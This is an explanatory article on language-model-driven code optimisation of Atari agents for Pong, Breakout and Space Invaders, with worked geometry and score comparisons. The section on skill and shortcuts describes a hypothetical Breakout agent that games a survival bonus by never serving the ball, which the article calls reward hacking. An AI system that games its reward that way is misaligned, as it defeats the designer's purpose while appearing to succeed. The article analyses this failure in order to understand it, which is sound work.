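# Under-specified game-playing agents: what an optimiser discovers in Atari-style games, and how it takes shortcuts in the reward

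## What is an under-specified game-playing agent, and what counts as a shortcut?

An under-specified game-playing agent is a game-playing program that its designer has deliberately left unfinished. The designer decides which functions the program has and what each one takes in and returns, but leaves their behaviour blank, random or only partly described. An optimiser then fills in the behaviour by running the agent, collecting a record of its play, and changing the agent so that later attempts score higher. Much of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, because they are simple, run quickly on modern computers and keep their own score.

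Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, built such an agent for Breakout, the game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Their starting program had three functions, which were meant to predict where the falling ball would reach the paddle's height, choose a target position for the paddle, and move the paddle there. Only the last worked. The other two always returned nothing, so the agent had no target and never moved its paddle. Nie and colleagues call this agent "intentionally underspecified". The optimiser, a language model that rewrote the code after reading records of play, had to discover how to return the ball reliably and aim it at useful bricks.

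An optimiser with this much freedom can reach a high score by playing well. It can also find a shortcut, which is a way to score highly without doing what the designer wanted, or one that works only under the exact training conditions.

### Basic terms and the Atari environment

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, supplies the vocabulary. Time runs in steps, numbered $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$

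- State, $s_t$: everything that determines what the game does next.
- Observation, $o_t = O(s_t)$: the part or summary of the state that the agent receives.
- Action, $a_t \in A$: the agent's choice from a fixed set of moves.
- Policy, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$: the rule, neural network or program that turns an observation into an action.
- Reward, $r_t = \text{score}_{t+1} - \text{score}_t$: in Atari games, usually the change in the score.
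- Episode, $(o_0, a_0, r_0, o_1, \dots, o_T)$: one play of the game from reset to finish.
- Return, $G = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}$: the total reward of an episode.

Because each reward is a change in score, the return of a game that starts at zero is its final score. Many learning algorithms use a discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which makes later points count for less.

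Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, released the software that puts Atari games into this form. It wraps an emulator of the console and gives the agent a 160 by 210 pixel image of the screen 60 times per second of play. The joystick has three positions on each axis and a single button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions. An episode ends when the game does, or after a preset number of frames. Bellemare and colleagues added the frame limit because an agent could otherwise prolong a game of Tennis forever by refusing to serve.

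A policy that plays from pixels first has to find objects such as the ball. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) removes that step by converting each screen into a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and colour. The software can detect the objects by colour or read them from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which is about 50 times faster and keeps track of objects that blink or pass behind others. To learn what each byte held, the researchers recorded games and looked for correlations between positions on screen and values in memory. This matters for studying shortcuts because, when an agent plays from an explicit list of objects, a researcher can check whether a bad move came from misreading the screen or from reasoning badly about it.

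*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers as Nie's, also lists a velocity for each object. The agents need it because their policies have no memory, and a single position does not show which way a ball is moving.

This is one observation from Breakout that Nie and colleagues print, rearranged as a table. Positions are in pixels, and $y$ grows downwards.

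| Name in the data | Object | x | y | Width | Height | dx | dy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | paddle | 99 | 189 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball | ball | 7 | 193 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| RB | red bricks | 8 | 57 | 144 | 6 | – | – |
| OB | orange bricks | 8 | 63 | 144 | 6 | – | – |
| YB | yellow bricks | 8 | 69 | 144 | 6 | – | – |
| GB | green bricks | 8 | 75 | 144 | 6 | – | – |
| AB | aqua bricks | 8 | 81 | 144 | 6 | – | – |
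| BB | blue bricks | 8 | 87 | 144 | 6 | – | – |

The observation also contains the number of lives, 5, and the latest reward, 0. The brick wall is intact, since every row still spans the full 144 pixels. The ball is still falling, but it is already level with the bottom of the paddle and about 90 pixels to its left, so the agent has missed it. The reward doesn't reflect the miss, because an agent that misses in Breakout loses a life but no points. The list also leaves out the side walls, because OCAtari treats fixed scenery as background. To predict a bounce, an agent has to get the position of the walls from its designer or work it out from the ball's path.

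### The rules of the three games

In Pong, the agent controls the right-hand paddle against a computer opponent. A side scores a point when the other side misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins, according to the cartridge manual (Atari, 1978). The agent gains a point of reward when the ball passes the opponent and loses one when the ball passes its own paddle (Farama Foundation, *Pong* documentation). The return of a finished game is therefore the margin of victory or defeat, from −21 to 21, so a return of 12 means a win by 21 to 9.

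Breakout gives the player five balls, which the Atari software counts as five lives. Under Atari's rules, red and orange bricks are worth 7 points each, yellow and green 4, and aqua and blue 1. Clearing the first wall brings up a second, and clearing both earns the maximum of 864 points. Each wall is therefore worth 432 points, and a score below that means part of the first wall is still standing. One brick of each colour adds up to 24 points, so each row must hold 18 bricks. The top two rows, red and orange, contain a third of the bricks but are worth 58% of the points. They are also the hardest to exploit, because the ball speeds up when it hits the higher bricks.

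In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at rows of aliens and dodges their fire. Three shields absorb shots from both the player and the aliens. The player has three lives and can have only one bullet in flight, so a player who misses can't fire again until the bullet leaves the screen. The player scores points by hitting aliens, and Kuang and colleagues put the achievable score at several thousand.

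### What a designer can fix or leave open

A designer makes at least five separate choices about a game-playing agent, and can be precise about one while saying almost nothing about another.

The objective is what the designer wants to happen, while the feedback is what the optimiser receives, namely rewards, recordings of play and any written comments on them. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page lists the goal as destroying the wall and the reward as points that depend on a brick's colour. An agent that clears the whole wall satisfies both. An agent that clears only part of it can score more while leaving more of the wall standing, because one red brick is worth as many points as seven blue ones. Nie and colleagues add a written message to the feedback, and its wording changes when the score crosses thresholds that they set in advance.

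The function interfaces determine how many parts the program has, what passes between them and which actions it can take. Researchers may restrict an agent to the few actions that a game uses. In its *Environment Specifications*, the Farama Foundation asks them to report this choice because it can have a large effect on performance. Kuang and colleagues gave their Breakout agent three actions (left, right and stay) and had the software launch the ball.

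Documentation covers the comments and instructions that come with the code, and the Breakout agent's was detailed. Nie and colleagues included the positions of the side walls, the value of each row, and the advice that a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball bounce among the high-scoring ones at the top. The optimiser was given the idea of tunnelling and had to turn it into code that worked out the geometry, which is a smaller discovery than the phrase "intentionally underspecified" might suggest.

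Documentation can also be wrong. In both studies, the comments for Pong label action 2 "down" and prescribe it when the paddle's $y$ is greater than the ball's. Since $y$ increases downwards, the paddle is then below the ball and has to move up. The finished agent of Kuang and colleagues follows this rule and wins 21–0, so the action number was evidently right and only the word "down" was wrong.

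The remaining choice is how much the starting code already does. It can range from a function with only a name and a description to one that already plays the game and only needs improving. In Space Invaders, the starting agent of Nie and colleagues fires at random whenever it has no bullet in flight, while that of Kuang and colleagues waits for an alien to come within five pixels of its own horizontal position. Nie and colleagues call the interfaces, documentation and starting code together the starting artifact, which is what the optimiser has before any play takes place.

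Different kinds of optimiser can do different things with that material. Gradient-based reinforcement learning usually represents the policy as a neural network and adjusts the network's weights in the direction that should raise the return. It cannot edit an ordinary program, because code has no gradient, and it needs a great deal of play: the networks that Nie and colleagues trained for comparison took 10 million steps per run. Evolutionary search produces many variants of an agent, keeps those that score best and varies them again. It can work on programs, but Kuang and colleagues argue that it struggles because edits can be combined in so many ways. A language model reads the code, the comments and the record of play, then proposes a particular change. In the Atari experiments of Nie and colleagues, it made only 20 or 30 changes per run, using Trace, a framework that records which functions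 produced which actions. Only the language model can use documentation, and it can also draw on whatever its training text contained about Breakout. Those experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, so their scores don't show the limits of current models.

### Skill, and three things that resemble it

Suppose an optimiser has finished training a Breakout agent, and the agent's score is high or has at least stopped rising. Four hypothetical agents could all fit this description.

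One agent calculates from the ball's position and velocity where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and gets the paddle there in time. It still does so when the ball starts from an unfamiliar place or moves slightly faster. This is real skill because the agent achieves what the designer wanted by a method that does not depend on the details of the games it trained on.

Another agent returns every ball with the middle of its paddle. The ball ends up looping through a gap it has already cleared, so the score stops rising. The agent could score more by hitting the ball with the paddle's edge to change its angle, but its first attempts at this miss the ball, and an optimiser that keeps only improvements discards them. The score accurately reflects how well the agent plays, but the agent is stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although much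 better policies exist.

A designer who worries about lost balls in Breakout might add a bonus of one point for every step on which the agent still has all five lives. The Farama Foundation notes that the standard version of the game does not serve the ball until the player presses the fire button, and that an idle game never ends. An agent that never presses the button collects 4,000 points in 4,000 steps without hitting a brick. An agent that plays properly and loses its first ball at step 1,000 misses 3,000 bonus points, more than three times what all the bricks in the game are worth. The idle agent is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

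The fourth agent contains a long table, copied from one successful game, that pairs each position of the ball with a position for the paddle. If every game unfolds identically, the agent breaks bricks and earns points as the designer hoped. The strategy is brittle, because if a single action is delayed, the ball leaves the recorded path and the table has no entry for its new position. The Atari software can produce such disturbances by randomly repeating the previous action with a chosen probability, often 0.25. Nie and Kuang, with their respective colleagues, both set this probability to zero, in Nie's case because it made optimisation more stable. Scores obtained this way can't alone show whether an agent calculates the ball's path or has memorised it, but a reader can tell from the code.

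Only the third of these verdicts requires knowing what the designer wanted, and it can be hard to judge. Once a Breakout player has opened a tunnel through the wall, the ball can bounce above the wall and score for a long time while the paddle does nothing. This is excellent play if the designer wants the wall gone, and the Farama Foundation recommends it. But if the designer set up the game to train quick paddle control, the same play is a shortcut because the agent scores without practising that skill, even though the code and the score are the same.

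This is why leaving the behaviour open differs from leaving the goal open. Nie and colleagues left the behaviour open. Failures are then usually easy to see. An agent that never moves its paddle, for example, scores next to nothing, and the record of play shows why. A better optimiser is more likely to fix this kind of failure. A designer leaves the goal open, often without noticing, when the reward omits something that matters, as the bonus for unspent lives does. The failure then looks like success, and improving the optimiser makes the agent more likely to find it.

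The two also interact, because the more of the behaviour a designer leaves unspecified, the more programs the optimiser can reach, including those that exploit a gap in the goal. A narrow interface reduces the number of programs it can reach. In the version of Breakout that Kuang and colleagues used, the software serves the ball automatically, so the optimiser could not have produced an agent that refuses to serve, whatever bonus the designer offered.

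## How does an optimiser turn a near-empty program into a working player?

A score alone is a poor guide to rewriting a program. If a Pong agent loses 21–0, the optimiser can't tell from the score whether the agent misjudged the ball's path or judged it correctly and moved the paddle the wrong way. Trace, the framework behind the Atari agents described so far, addresses this by recording how the program arrived at each action.

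*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) describes Trace, a system modelled on the software that trains neural networks. That software uses automatic differentiation, or AutoDiff, which works backwards through a calculation to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Program code has no gradient, so Trace instead passes a record of the calculation to a language model, which uses it to work out what to change.

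### One cycle of optimisation

The designer first marks some functions as trainable, which lets the optimiser rewrite their source code. In the Pong agent of Kuang and colleagues, one trainable function predicts the height at which the ball will reach the paddle, and another chooses the action. The code that runs them in that order is not trainable, so the optimiser can't merge them or change their order. Each cycle then has four steps.

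1. The agent plays a stretch of the game, up to 400 steps in Pong. Trace logs the values that pass between functions and links each one to the inputs and the function code that produced it.
2. The agent plays a longer evaluation game of about 4,000 steps. Software turns the score into a short written message, which for a losing agent begins "Your score is -5 points".
3. The training program attaches this message to the last observation in the recorded stretch. Trace follows the links backwards from there and keeps the part of the record that connects the observation to the trainable functions.
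4. OptoPrime, the optimiser that Cheng and colleagues built for Trace, sends this material to a language model in a single query. The model writes out its reasoning and then new code for the functions.

If the new code crashes, Trace uses the error message as feedback, and the next rewrite can fix the error. Kuang and colleagues ran 20 cycles per game. For Pong, this took roughly 88,000 steps of play, counting both the recorded stretches and the evaluation games.

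### The formal problem

Cheng and colleagues call this kind of problem Optimization with Trace Oracle, or OPTO. Three things define it, written $(\Theta, \omega, \mathcal{T})$.

- $\Theta$ is the set of parameters that the optimiser may choose from. In Pong, one parameter $\theta$ is a complete pair of function bodies, so $\Theta$ contains every such pair that fits the fixed interfaces.
- $\omega$ is the context, a fixed instruction for interpreting feedback. It might be "Maximize return", and OptoPrime's default is "Follow the feedback".
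- $\mathcal{T}$ is the trace oracle. Given a parameter, it runs the program and returns a pair $(f, g)$.

Here $f$ is the feedback, which can be a number, a written comment or an error message. The graph $g$ is the record of the run. Its nodes are values, its arrows lead from inputs to results, and it contains no loops. The feedback belongs to exactly one output node of the graph. One round of optimisation is then

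$$(f_i, g_i) = \mathcal{T}(\theta_i), \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \text{Optimiser}(\omega, \theta_i, f_i, g_i).$$

For a single step of Pong, the graph has this structure, with $\hat{y}_t$ standing for the predicted height:

$$(o_t, \theta_{\text{predict}}) \to \hat{y}_t, \qquad (\hat{y}_t, o_t, \theta_{\text{select}}) \to a_t, \qquad a_t \to o_{t+1}.$$

Over 400 steps, the same two pieces of code feed into 400 predictions and 400 actions. A reader of the graph can find a step where the ball got past the paddle and check whether the prediction was wrong or the action didn't follow it.

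An example from Cheng and colleagues shows what the graph adds. A program turns a number $x$ into $a$ by "negative scaling", computes $y = 1 + a$, and outputs $z = a \times y$. With $x = -1$, the output is 6, and the feedback is that it should be larger. Someone who knows only the output can't tell whether to raise or lower $x$. The graph also contains the intermediate values $a = 2$ and $y = 3$. Since $x = -1$ gives $a = 2$, the scaling multiplies by −2, so a more negative $x$ will raise the output. At $x = -2$, the output is 4 × 5 = 20.

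Cheng and colleagues tested whether OptoPrime benefits from the graph by hiding it. On 30 randomly generated numerical problems, OptoPrime matched Adam, a standard gradient-based method, when it had the graph but struggled without it. Hiding the graph also made performance much worse and less stable when OptoPrime wrote control code for a simulated robot arm. Neither Atari study repeated this test, so how much the graph contributed to the game scores is unknown.

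The graph also becomes harder to use as it grows. In automatic differentiation, the message passed back to each value has a fixed size, but Cheng and colleagues proved that for general programs, in the worst case, the message must grow at least in proportion to the number of recorded values. The robot tasks lasted 10 steps, whereas an Atari game lasts hundreds or thousands, and a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Kuang and colleagues therefore capped the recorded stretch of Pong at 400 steps.

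OptoPrime also has a simple memory of earlier parameters and the feedback they received. This helps when one piece of feedback is uninformative, as a bare score often is. In a traffic-light problem, Cheng and colleagues found the memory crucial to good performance. Both Atari studies set the memory size to five.

### The Pong agent before and after

In the starting Pong agent, the prediction function returns the ball's current height. The action function checks that this number exists but ignores its value and picks one of the two movement actions at random, so the paddle moves up and down regardless of where the ball is.

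The documentation around this code is much more detailed. It places the top wall at $y = 30$, the bottom wall at $y = 190$ and the agent's paddle at $x = 140$. It specifies that the prediction function should find where the ball will cross the paddle's line, allowing for bounces, and gives a rule for choosing the action. The optimiser had to turn this description into working geometric calculations and then tune the paddle's movements.

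The best agent, which appeared at iteration 11, first works out how many steps the ball needs to reach the paddle's line, and how high it would be by then if there were no walls:

$$n = \frac{140 - x}{dx}, \qquad y' = y + n \cdot dy.$$

If $y'$ lies beyond a wall, the agent reflects it back into the playing area. A height above 190 becomes $380 - y'$, and one below 30 becomes $60 - y'$. The constants are twice the wall positions because a ball that would have travelled some distance past the wall ends up the same distance in front of it. The agent repeats this until the height lies between the walls, then limits the target to the range from 40 to 180.

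Suppose the ball is at $x = 80$, $y = 100$ and moves 4 pixels right and 8 pixels down per step. It needs $(140 - 80)/4 = 15$ steps to reach the paddle's line. Without walls it would be at $100 + 15 \times 8 = 220$, which is 30 pixels past the bottom wall, so the agent predicts $380 - 220 = 160$. This matches the ball's actual path, since it reaches the wall after 11.25 steps and rises 30 pixels in the remaining 3.75. An agent that steered towards the ball's current height would aim 60 pixels too high.

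The action function then compares the target with the centre of the paddle. If the distance between them is within a tolerance, it leaves the paddle still, which stops the paddle from jittering around the target. The tolerance depends on the ball's distance and vertical speed, and is about 6.4 pixels in this example. If the paddle's centre is at 110, it is 50 pixels from the target, so the agent moves it.

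The finished code never checks which way the ball is going. If the ball in the example were moving left, $n$ would be −15 and the formula would give a target of 80, which is where the ball crossed the paddle's line 15 steps earlier. So while the ball travels towards the opponent, the agent moves back to where it last hit the ball. This does no obvious harm, since the formula gives a proper forecast as soon as the ball heads back.

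Nie and colleagues print another finished Pong agent, developed from almost the same starting code. It too extrapolates the ball's path and reflects it off the walls, but it stands still while the ball moves away. It also mistakenly adds part of the ball's vertical speed to the prediction a second time. In the example this shifts the target from 160 to about 163, but the error shrinks to zero as the ball approaches. The two agents share the method described in the documentation and differ in details it left open, which is consistent with the optimiser taking its main idea from the documentation and improvising the rest.

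### Why "down" moves the paddle up

The official action list helps to explain the wrong label on action 2 in the Pong documentation. On its *Pong* page, the Farama Foundation names action 2 RIGHT and action 3 LEFT, with no mention of up or down. The names come from the controller. Some Atari games used a wheel instead of a joystick, and the Farama Foundation explains that for these games RIGHT and LEFT mean turning the wheel. *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024), which used the same version of the controls, reports that RIGHT moves the Pong paddle up and LEFT moves it down.

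The action codes therefore move the paddle as the rule requires. In the worked example, the paddle is at 110 and has to reach 160, which is lower on the screen. The code returns action 3, which moves the paddle down, although it is labelled "up" in the code's comment.

The error is harmless unless someone corrects only half of it. If a language model had noticed that $y$ increases downwards and swapped the codes to match the words, the paddle would have moved away from the ball. Both finished agents kept the codes. We can't tell from the finished code whether the optimiser simply followed the written rule or checked it against the recorded paddle positions, which show the effect of every action.

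### Scores, times and code size

Kuang and colleagues compared their agents with human reference scores and with two standard reinforcement learning methods, DQN and PPO. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the future return of each action, while PPO adjusts a network's action probabilities directly, in limited steps. Training times are in brackets.

| Game | Code agent | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
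| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,668.7 |

The code agent reached the maximum score in Pong. In Breakout it scored more than eleven times the human score, but less than PPO and less than the 432 points for clearing the first wall. In Space Invaders it scored higher than PPO but lower than both DQN and the human players. It took less time than either neural method in every game, ranging from 52% less than PPO in Breakout to 98% less than DQN in Space Invaders.

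These time savings depend on which neural agents the code agent is compared with. The neural training times come from public experiment logs of runs with eight copies of the game in parallel, while the code agent used one. More copies make neural training much faster. Kuang and colleagues themselves cite an optimised system that reaches about 450 points in Breakout in 33 minutes, which beats the code agent on both score and time. For Pong, the researchers counted time only until the neural agent reached its peak, but for the other two games they counted the whole training run, including any time after the peak. The code agents also started with a list of objects and several paragraphs of advice, whereas the standard DQN and PPO agents learn from the screen image.

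The programs grew as they improved. Kuang and colleagues measured each program's length, deepest nesting of "if" statements, and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code).

| Game | Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Deepest nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | start | 49 | 2 | 1 |
| Pong | iteration 6 | 94 | 9 | 1 |
| Pong | best (iteration 11) | 131 | 16 | 2 |
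| Breakout | start | 95 | 5 | 1 |
| Breakout | iteration 11 | 134 | 24 | 3 |
| Breakout | best (iteration 20) | 125 | 24 | 3 |
| Space Invaders | start | 117 | 20 | 3 |
| Space Invaders | iteration 9 | 146 | 28 | 3 |
| Space Invaders | best (iteration 10) | 146 | 28 | 3 |

The Pong program grew the most proportionally, from 2 paths to 16. The Space Invaders program grew least because its starting agent already contained rules for when to fire. The Breakout program lost nine lines between iteration 11 and its best version but didn't become simpler by the other two measures. Kuang and colleagues interpret this as the model reorganising the program's logic. The added code did not necessarily improve play. Some of the additions in Pong handle special cases, such as a ball with no horizontal movement, and Kuang and colleagues did not remove them one by one to see which affected the score.

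### A wider comparison over eight games

The larger study by Nie and colleagues gives a less flattering picture. It added Freeway, Asterix, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest to the original three games, and it gave the neural networks the same object data as the code agents, converted into numbers. Nie and colleagues put all scores on a common scale, on which a random player gets 0 and a human 100:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

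This table gives the medians, with the middle half of the results in brackets.

| Method | Minutes to best score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by a language model | 8.3 (4.3–21.0) | 44.3 (3.0–100.2) |
| PPO | 219.3 (163.3–255.2) | 108.1 (71.6–143.7) |
| DQN | 291.6 (184.3–469.1) | 71.5 (47.5–114.2) |

The code agents reached their best scores about 26 times sooner than PPO, but their median score was less than half as high. Their results also varied far more. A quarter of the scores were 3 or lower, barely better than random play, and a quarter were at or above human level. Pong, where the documentation can describe nearly the whole solution, is thus a favourable example of the method.

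The times are also hard to compare, because Nie and colleagues measured how long each run took to first reach its own highest score. A run that gets stuck early at a low score therefore counts as fast. The code runs ended after 20 or 30 rewrites, so they could not have peaked late. The median times were 8.3 minutes for the code to reach 44 and 219 minutes for PPO to reach 108. They do not show how long PPO took to pass 44, which a designer choosing between the two would want to know.

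The neural network baselines were not especially strong, either. A master's student built them in about three days by adapting existing code, using a few hand-chosen network sizes and no systematic tuning. Nie and colleagues meant them to represent what one developer can achieve in a reasonable time. Better tuning would probably have increased the networks' lead in score, and running more copies of the game in parallel would have reduced their disadvantage in time.

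### Code to Control: the same idea without a starting program

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model no starting program. For Atari games, the prompt describes the format of the observations, lists the available actions, and includes a general mission statement and ready-made code for looking up objects. The model writes a complete controller, which plays one episode. The model then receives the record of play and the score, and writes a revised version. There is no execution graph. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and each run was limited to 20 episodes, with one model call per episode.

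In Pong, one of the early controllers steered towards the ball's current height and stood still when it was within 8 pixels. It scored −8. The record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late, and the model changed the target to

$$\text{target} = y + 5 \cdot dy,$$

the ball's expected height five steps later. It also cut the tolerance from 8 pixels to 4. In the next episode the controller scored +18. The whole run had used 7 calls to the model and 25,312 steps of play by then.

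The idea of looking ahead came partly from the prompt, which advised the model to anticipate and warned that a controller that acts on where things are will act too late. The model identified that fault in this particular controller and proposed a concrete repair.

The repair is also much cruder than the geometry in the Trace agents, because it ignores the walls. Ten steps into the earlier worked example, the ball is at $y = 180$ and still falling. The controller would aim for 220, beyond the wall, although the ball will cross the paddle's line at 160. A score of +18 suggests that such cases were rare or that the paddle usually recovered in time. It also suggests that most of the 131 lines in the best program of Kuang and colleagues added only the last few points or did not improve the score at all.

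The controllers of Ahmed and colleagues outscored a PPO agent trained for 100,000 steps in all six games. After 20 million steps, PPO was ahead in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, while the controllers still led in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. Three other ways of using a language model did badly in Pong. A model that chose every move itself scored −17, and two systems that wrote a simulation of the game and planned with it scored −17 and −19. The controllers also run quickly because they don't use a language model once the code is written. They chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 1.29 seconds for the model that chose every move.

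When a controller is only a couple of dozen lines long, a language model can work out which line caused a bad move by reading the code alongside the record of play. Trace's graph may matter more for larger programs, in which an action depends on a chain of functions. The two research groups used different models, prompts and scoring procedures, so comparing their scores can't establish how much the graph helps.

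### Why the best version must be stored

The jump from −8 to +18 is unusual for a revision. Ahmed and colleagues ran each of the six games three times, for 360 episodes in all, and 72% of the episodes scored below the best controller already found in the same run. In 28% of episodes, the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous episode. The best controller appeared at a median of episode 5 out of 20, although some runs were still improving at episode 19.

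A simple calculation puts the 72% in perspective. Suppose the model had learned nothing, and each of the 20 controllers in a run was an independent draw with no tied scores. The $i$-th controller would then be the best so far with probability $1/i$, and the expected number of new records in a run would be

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{20} \approx 3.6.$$

If nothing were learned, 16.4 of the 20 episodes, or 82%, would be expected to score below the best so far. If the run improved at every step, none would. The observed figure is much closer to 82% than to zero. Without learning, the best controller would also be equally likely to appear at any point in the run, with a median around episode 10, but it came earlier. Tied scores make the comparison less exact, because a controller that equals the record does not count as below it. Still, the pattern looks like a few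 large early gains followed by fluctuation, rather than steady improvement.

Every revision ran, and no controller crashed or returned an invalid action. The problem is that a language model can replace a whole function based on one episode, and a change that fixes the latest failure can break something that the episode did not test. Kuang and colleagues likewise list occasional unstable edits among the limitations of their method. Gradient-based training, by contrast, changes all the weights slightly, so one update usually leaves most of the behaviour intact.

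At most points in a run, a designer who kept only the latest program would therefore have a worse player than one the optimiser had already written. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this by saving the best controller separately. OptoPrime's memory can't replace that saved copy, because it is meant to give the language model examples and holds only five entries. Kuang and colleagues found their best Space Invaders agent at iteration 10 of 20, so by the end of the run, a memory of the five latest versions would no longer have contained it.

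Choosing the version with the highest score can also mislead when scores vary by chance. The finished Space Invaders agent picks a random movement on about a tenth of its steps, so its score can change from one game to the next, and the highest-scoring version may just have been lucky. Replaying the stored program in fresh games would correct for this. Nie and colleagues evaluated their Pong agents over ten episodes, but their Breakout and Space Invaders agents over only one.

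Ahmed and colleagues save the best controller but always ask the model to revise the latest one, even when it is worse. This wastes some episodes, but it also lets the optimiser escape a local optimum, such as the Breakout agent that returns every ball with the middle of its paddle. Because the best version is saved, trying worse ones along the way doesn't put the final result at risk.

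## How much should the designer leave out of the starting agent?

For their Pong agents, Kuang and colleagues supplied a program and a written description of most of the solution, while Ahmed and colleagues supplied no program. Both optimisers still produced agents that easily beat the computer opponent. But Pong is one of the simplest Atari games, and what the designer leaves to the optimiser may matter more in a harder one.

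### Structure, documentation and starting code

The three parts of the starting artifact, as Nie and colleagues define it, narrow the optimiser's search in different ways.

The optimiser can't change the function structure of the Atari agents, so that structure is a hard limit. For example, the policies are stateless, so they have no memory. No optimiser can make them follow a rule like "if the last thousand steps brought no points, aim somewhere else", because they can't store the count. The benefit is that the optimiser doesn't waste attempts on the many programs that don't fit the structure.

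Documentation is a softer limit. A language model can write code that contradicts a comment, but the comment makes some programs much more likely than others. For example, both finished Pong agents calculate the wall bounces that their documentation mentions.

The model reads the starting code, which also determines what happens in the first recorded game. The Pong starting agent moves at random, so its first record shows what each movement action does to the paddle. The Breakout starting agent never moves, so its first record shows the path of the ball but nothing about the controls. The finished paddle function makes up for this because it already contains the correct action codes.

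### What the Breakout optimiser had to find out

Kuang and colleagues deliberately left some facts out of the Breakout documentation to see whether OptoPrime could recover them. In one experiment, they gave the position of the left wall as $x = 9$ and left the position of the right wall blank. The record of play contained this bounce:

| Step | Ball's x | Ball's dx |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 152 | +6 |
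| $t+1$ | 146 | −6 |

Without a wall, the ball would have reached $152 + 6 = 158$. It ended up at 146 instead. If the ball keeps its speed when it bounces, the wall must lie halfway between the two positions:

$$x_{\text{wall}} = \frac{158 + 146}{2} = 152.$$

OptoPrime wrote 152 into the documentation and completed the function that predicts where the ball will land. Kuang and colleagues present this as evidence that the optimiser can work out the rules of a game from sparse records.

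The inference was small, because the documentation already named a right wall and gave the position of the left one. Only the right wall's position was missing, and it could also be calculated from the bricks, without any bounce. An intact row starts at $x = 8$ and is 144 pixels wide, so its right edge is at 152.

The experiment also has little bearing on the Breakout score of 353. The complete starting program that Kuang and colleagues print in the same paper gives the right wall as $x = 152$, as does the one from Nie and colleagues. Kuang and colleagues report no separate score for the version with the blank.

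Tunnelling is similar, since the documentation had already recommended it. The finished programs also implement it less fully than their comments suggest.

The agent of Nie and colleagues has code comments about aiming for tunnels and looking for gaps, but the code finds the centre of the first red brick on the list, or the first orange one if no red bricks are left, and moves the paddle's target 4 pixels to one side without checking for gaps. It does this only while the falling ball is above $y = 120$. Below that, the target is the predicted landing point. The paddle is at $y = 189$, so a ball falling 4 pixels per step takes about 17 more steps to reach it, which gives the paddle time to move back under the ball.

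The agent of Kuang and colleagues searches for gaps by listing every opening wider than 6 pixels between neighbouring bricks. If the falling ball is above $y = 90$ and an opening lies within 30 pixels of the predicted landing point, the agent moves the paddle directly below the opening. Moving the paddle there doesn't direct the ball into the opening, and the agent also drops this target once the ball has fallen past $y = 90$. By the time the ball arrives, the agent aims only by offsetting the paddle 3 pixels from the landing point, on a side that depends on the ball's direction. The offset may help vary the ball's path, but the score of 353 probably comes much more from reliable returns than from tunnelling.

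### Experiments that changed the starting artifact

Neither Atari study compared scores from different starting artifacts. Nie and colleagues did make such comparisons outside games, in two experiments.

The first used two tasks from MLAgentBench, a set of machine learning problems for AI agents. Both tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests with public leaderboards. In Housing Price, a program predicts what houses sell for, and in Spaceship Titanic, it classifies the passengers of a fictional spaceship. The optimiser had to improve a program that trains a prediction model. One version of the starting program put everything in a single function. The other had separate functions for preparing the data, selecting features, training the model and making predictions. The single function's documentation combined that of the separate functions, so the two versions differed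 only in structure. Each version had five runs of 20 rewrites.

| Task | Result | One function | Several functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship Titanic | leaderboard entries beaten, best run | 72.7% | 86.6% |
| | accuracy, best run | 80.00% | 80.43% |
| | accuracy, mean of five runs | 79.65% | 79.69% |
| Housing Price | leaderboard entries beaten, best run | 75.6% | 54.6% |
| | error, best run (lower is better) | 0.129 | 0.141 |
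| | error, mean of five runs | 0.135 | 0.147 |

In Housing Price, the single function did better both on average and in its best run. In Spaceship Titanic, the two versions practically tied on average, with mean accuracies 0.04 percentage points apart. The leaderboard figures favour the other version there by 14 percentage points, but they compare only the best run of each version, and the gap corresponds to less than half a point of accuracy because so many entries have similar scores. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer a single function for Housing Price and no clear reason to prefer either structure for Spaceship Titanic.

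In 2026, Nie and colleagues ran a second experiment with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote a harness, the program that gives a language model instructions and tools and acts on its replies. The model inside the harness, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to complete tasks in a computer terminal. The researchers optimised three starting harnesses under the same settings, training only on tasks from the TBLite benchmark. They then tested each result on 15 tasks from TBLite and 15 from a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0.

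| Starting harness | TBLite tasks solved | Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single file | 12 of 15 (0.800) | 4 of 15 (0.267) |
| Terminus-2, an existing harness | 12 of 15 (0.800) | 6 of 15 (0.400) |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, an existing harness | 5 of 15 (0.333) | 5 of 15 (0.333) |

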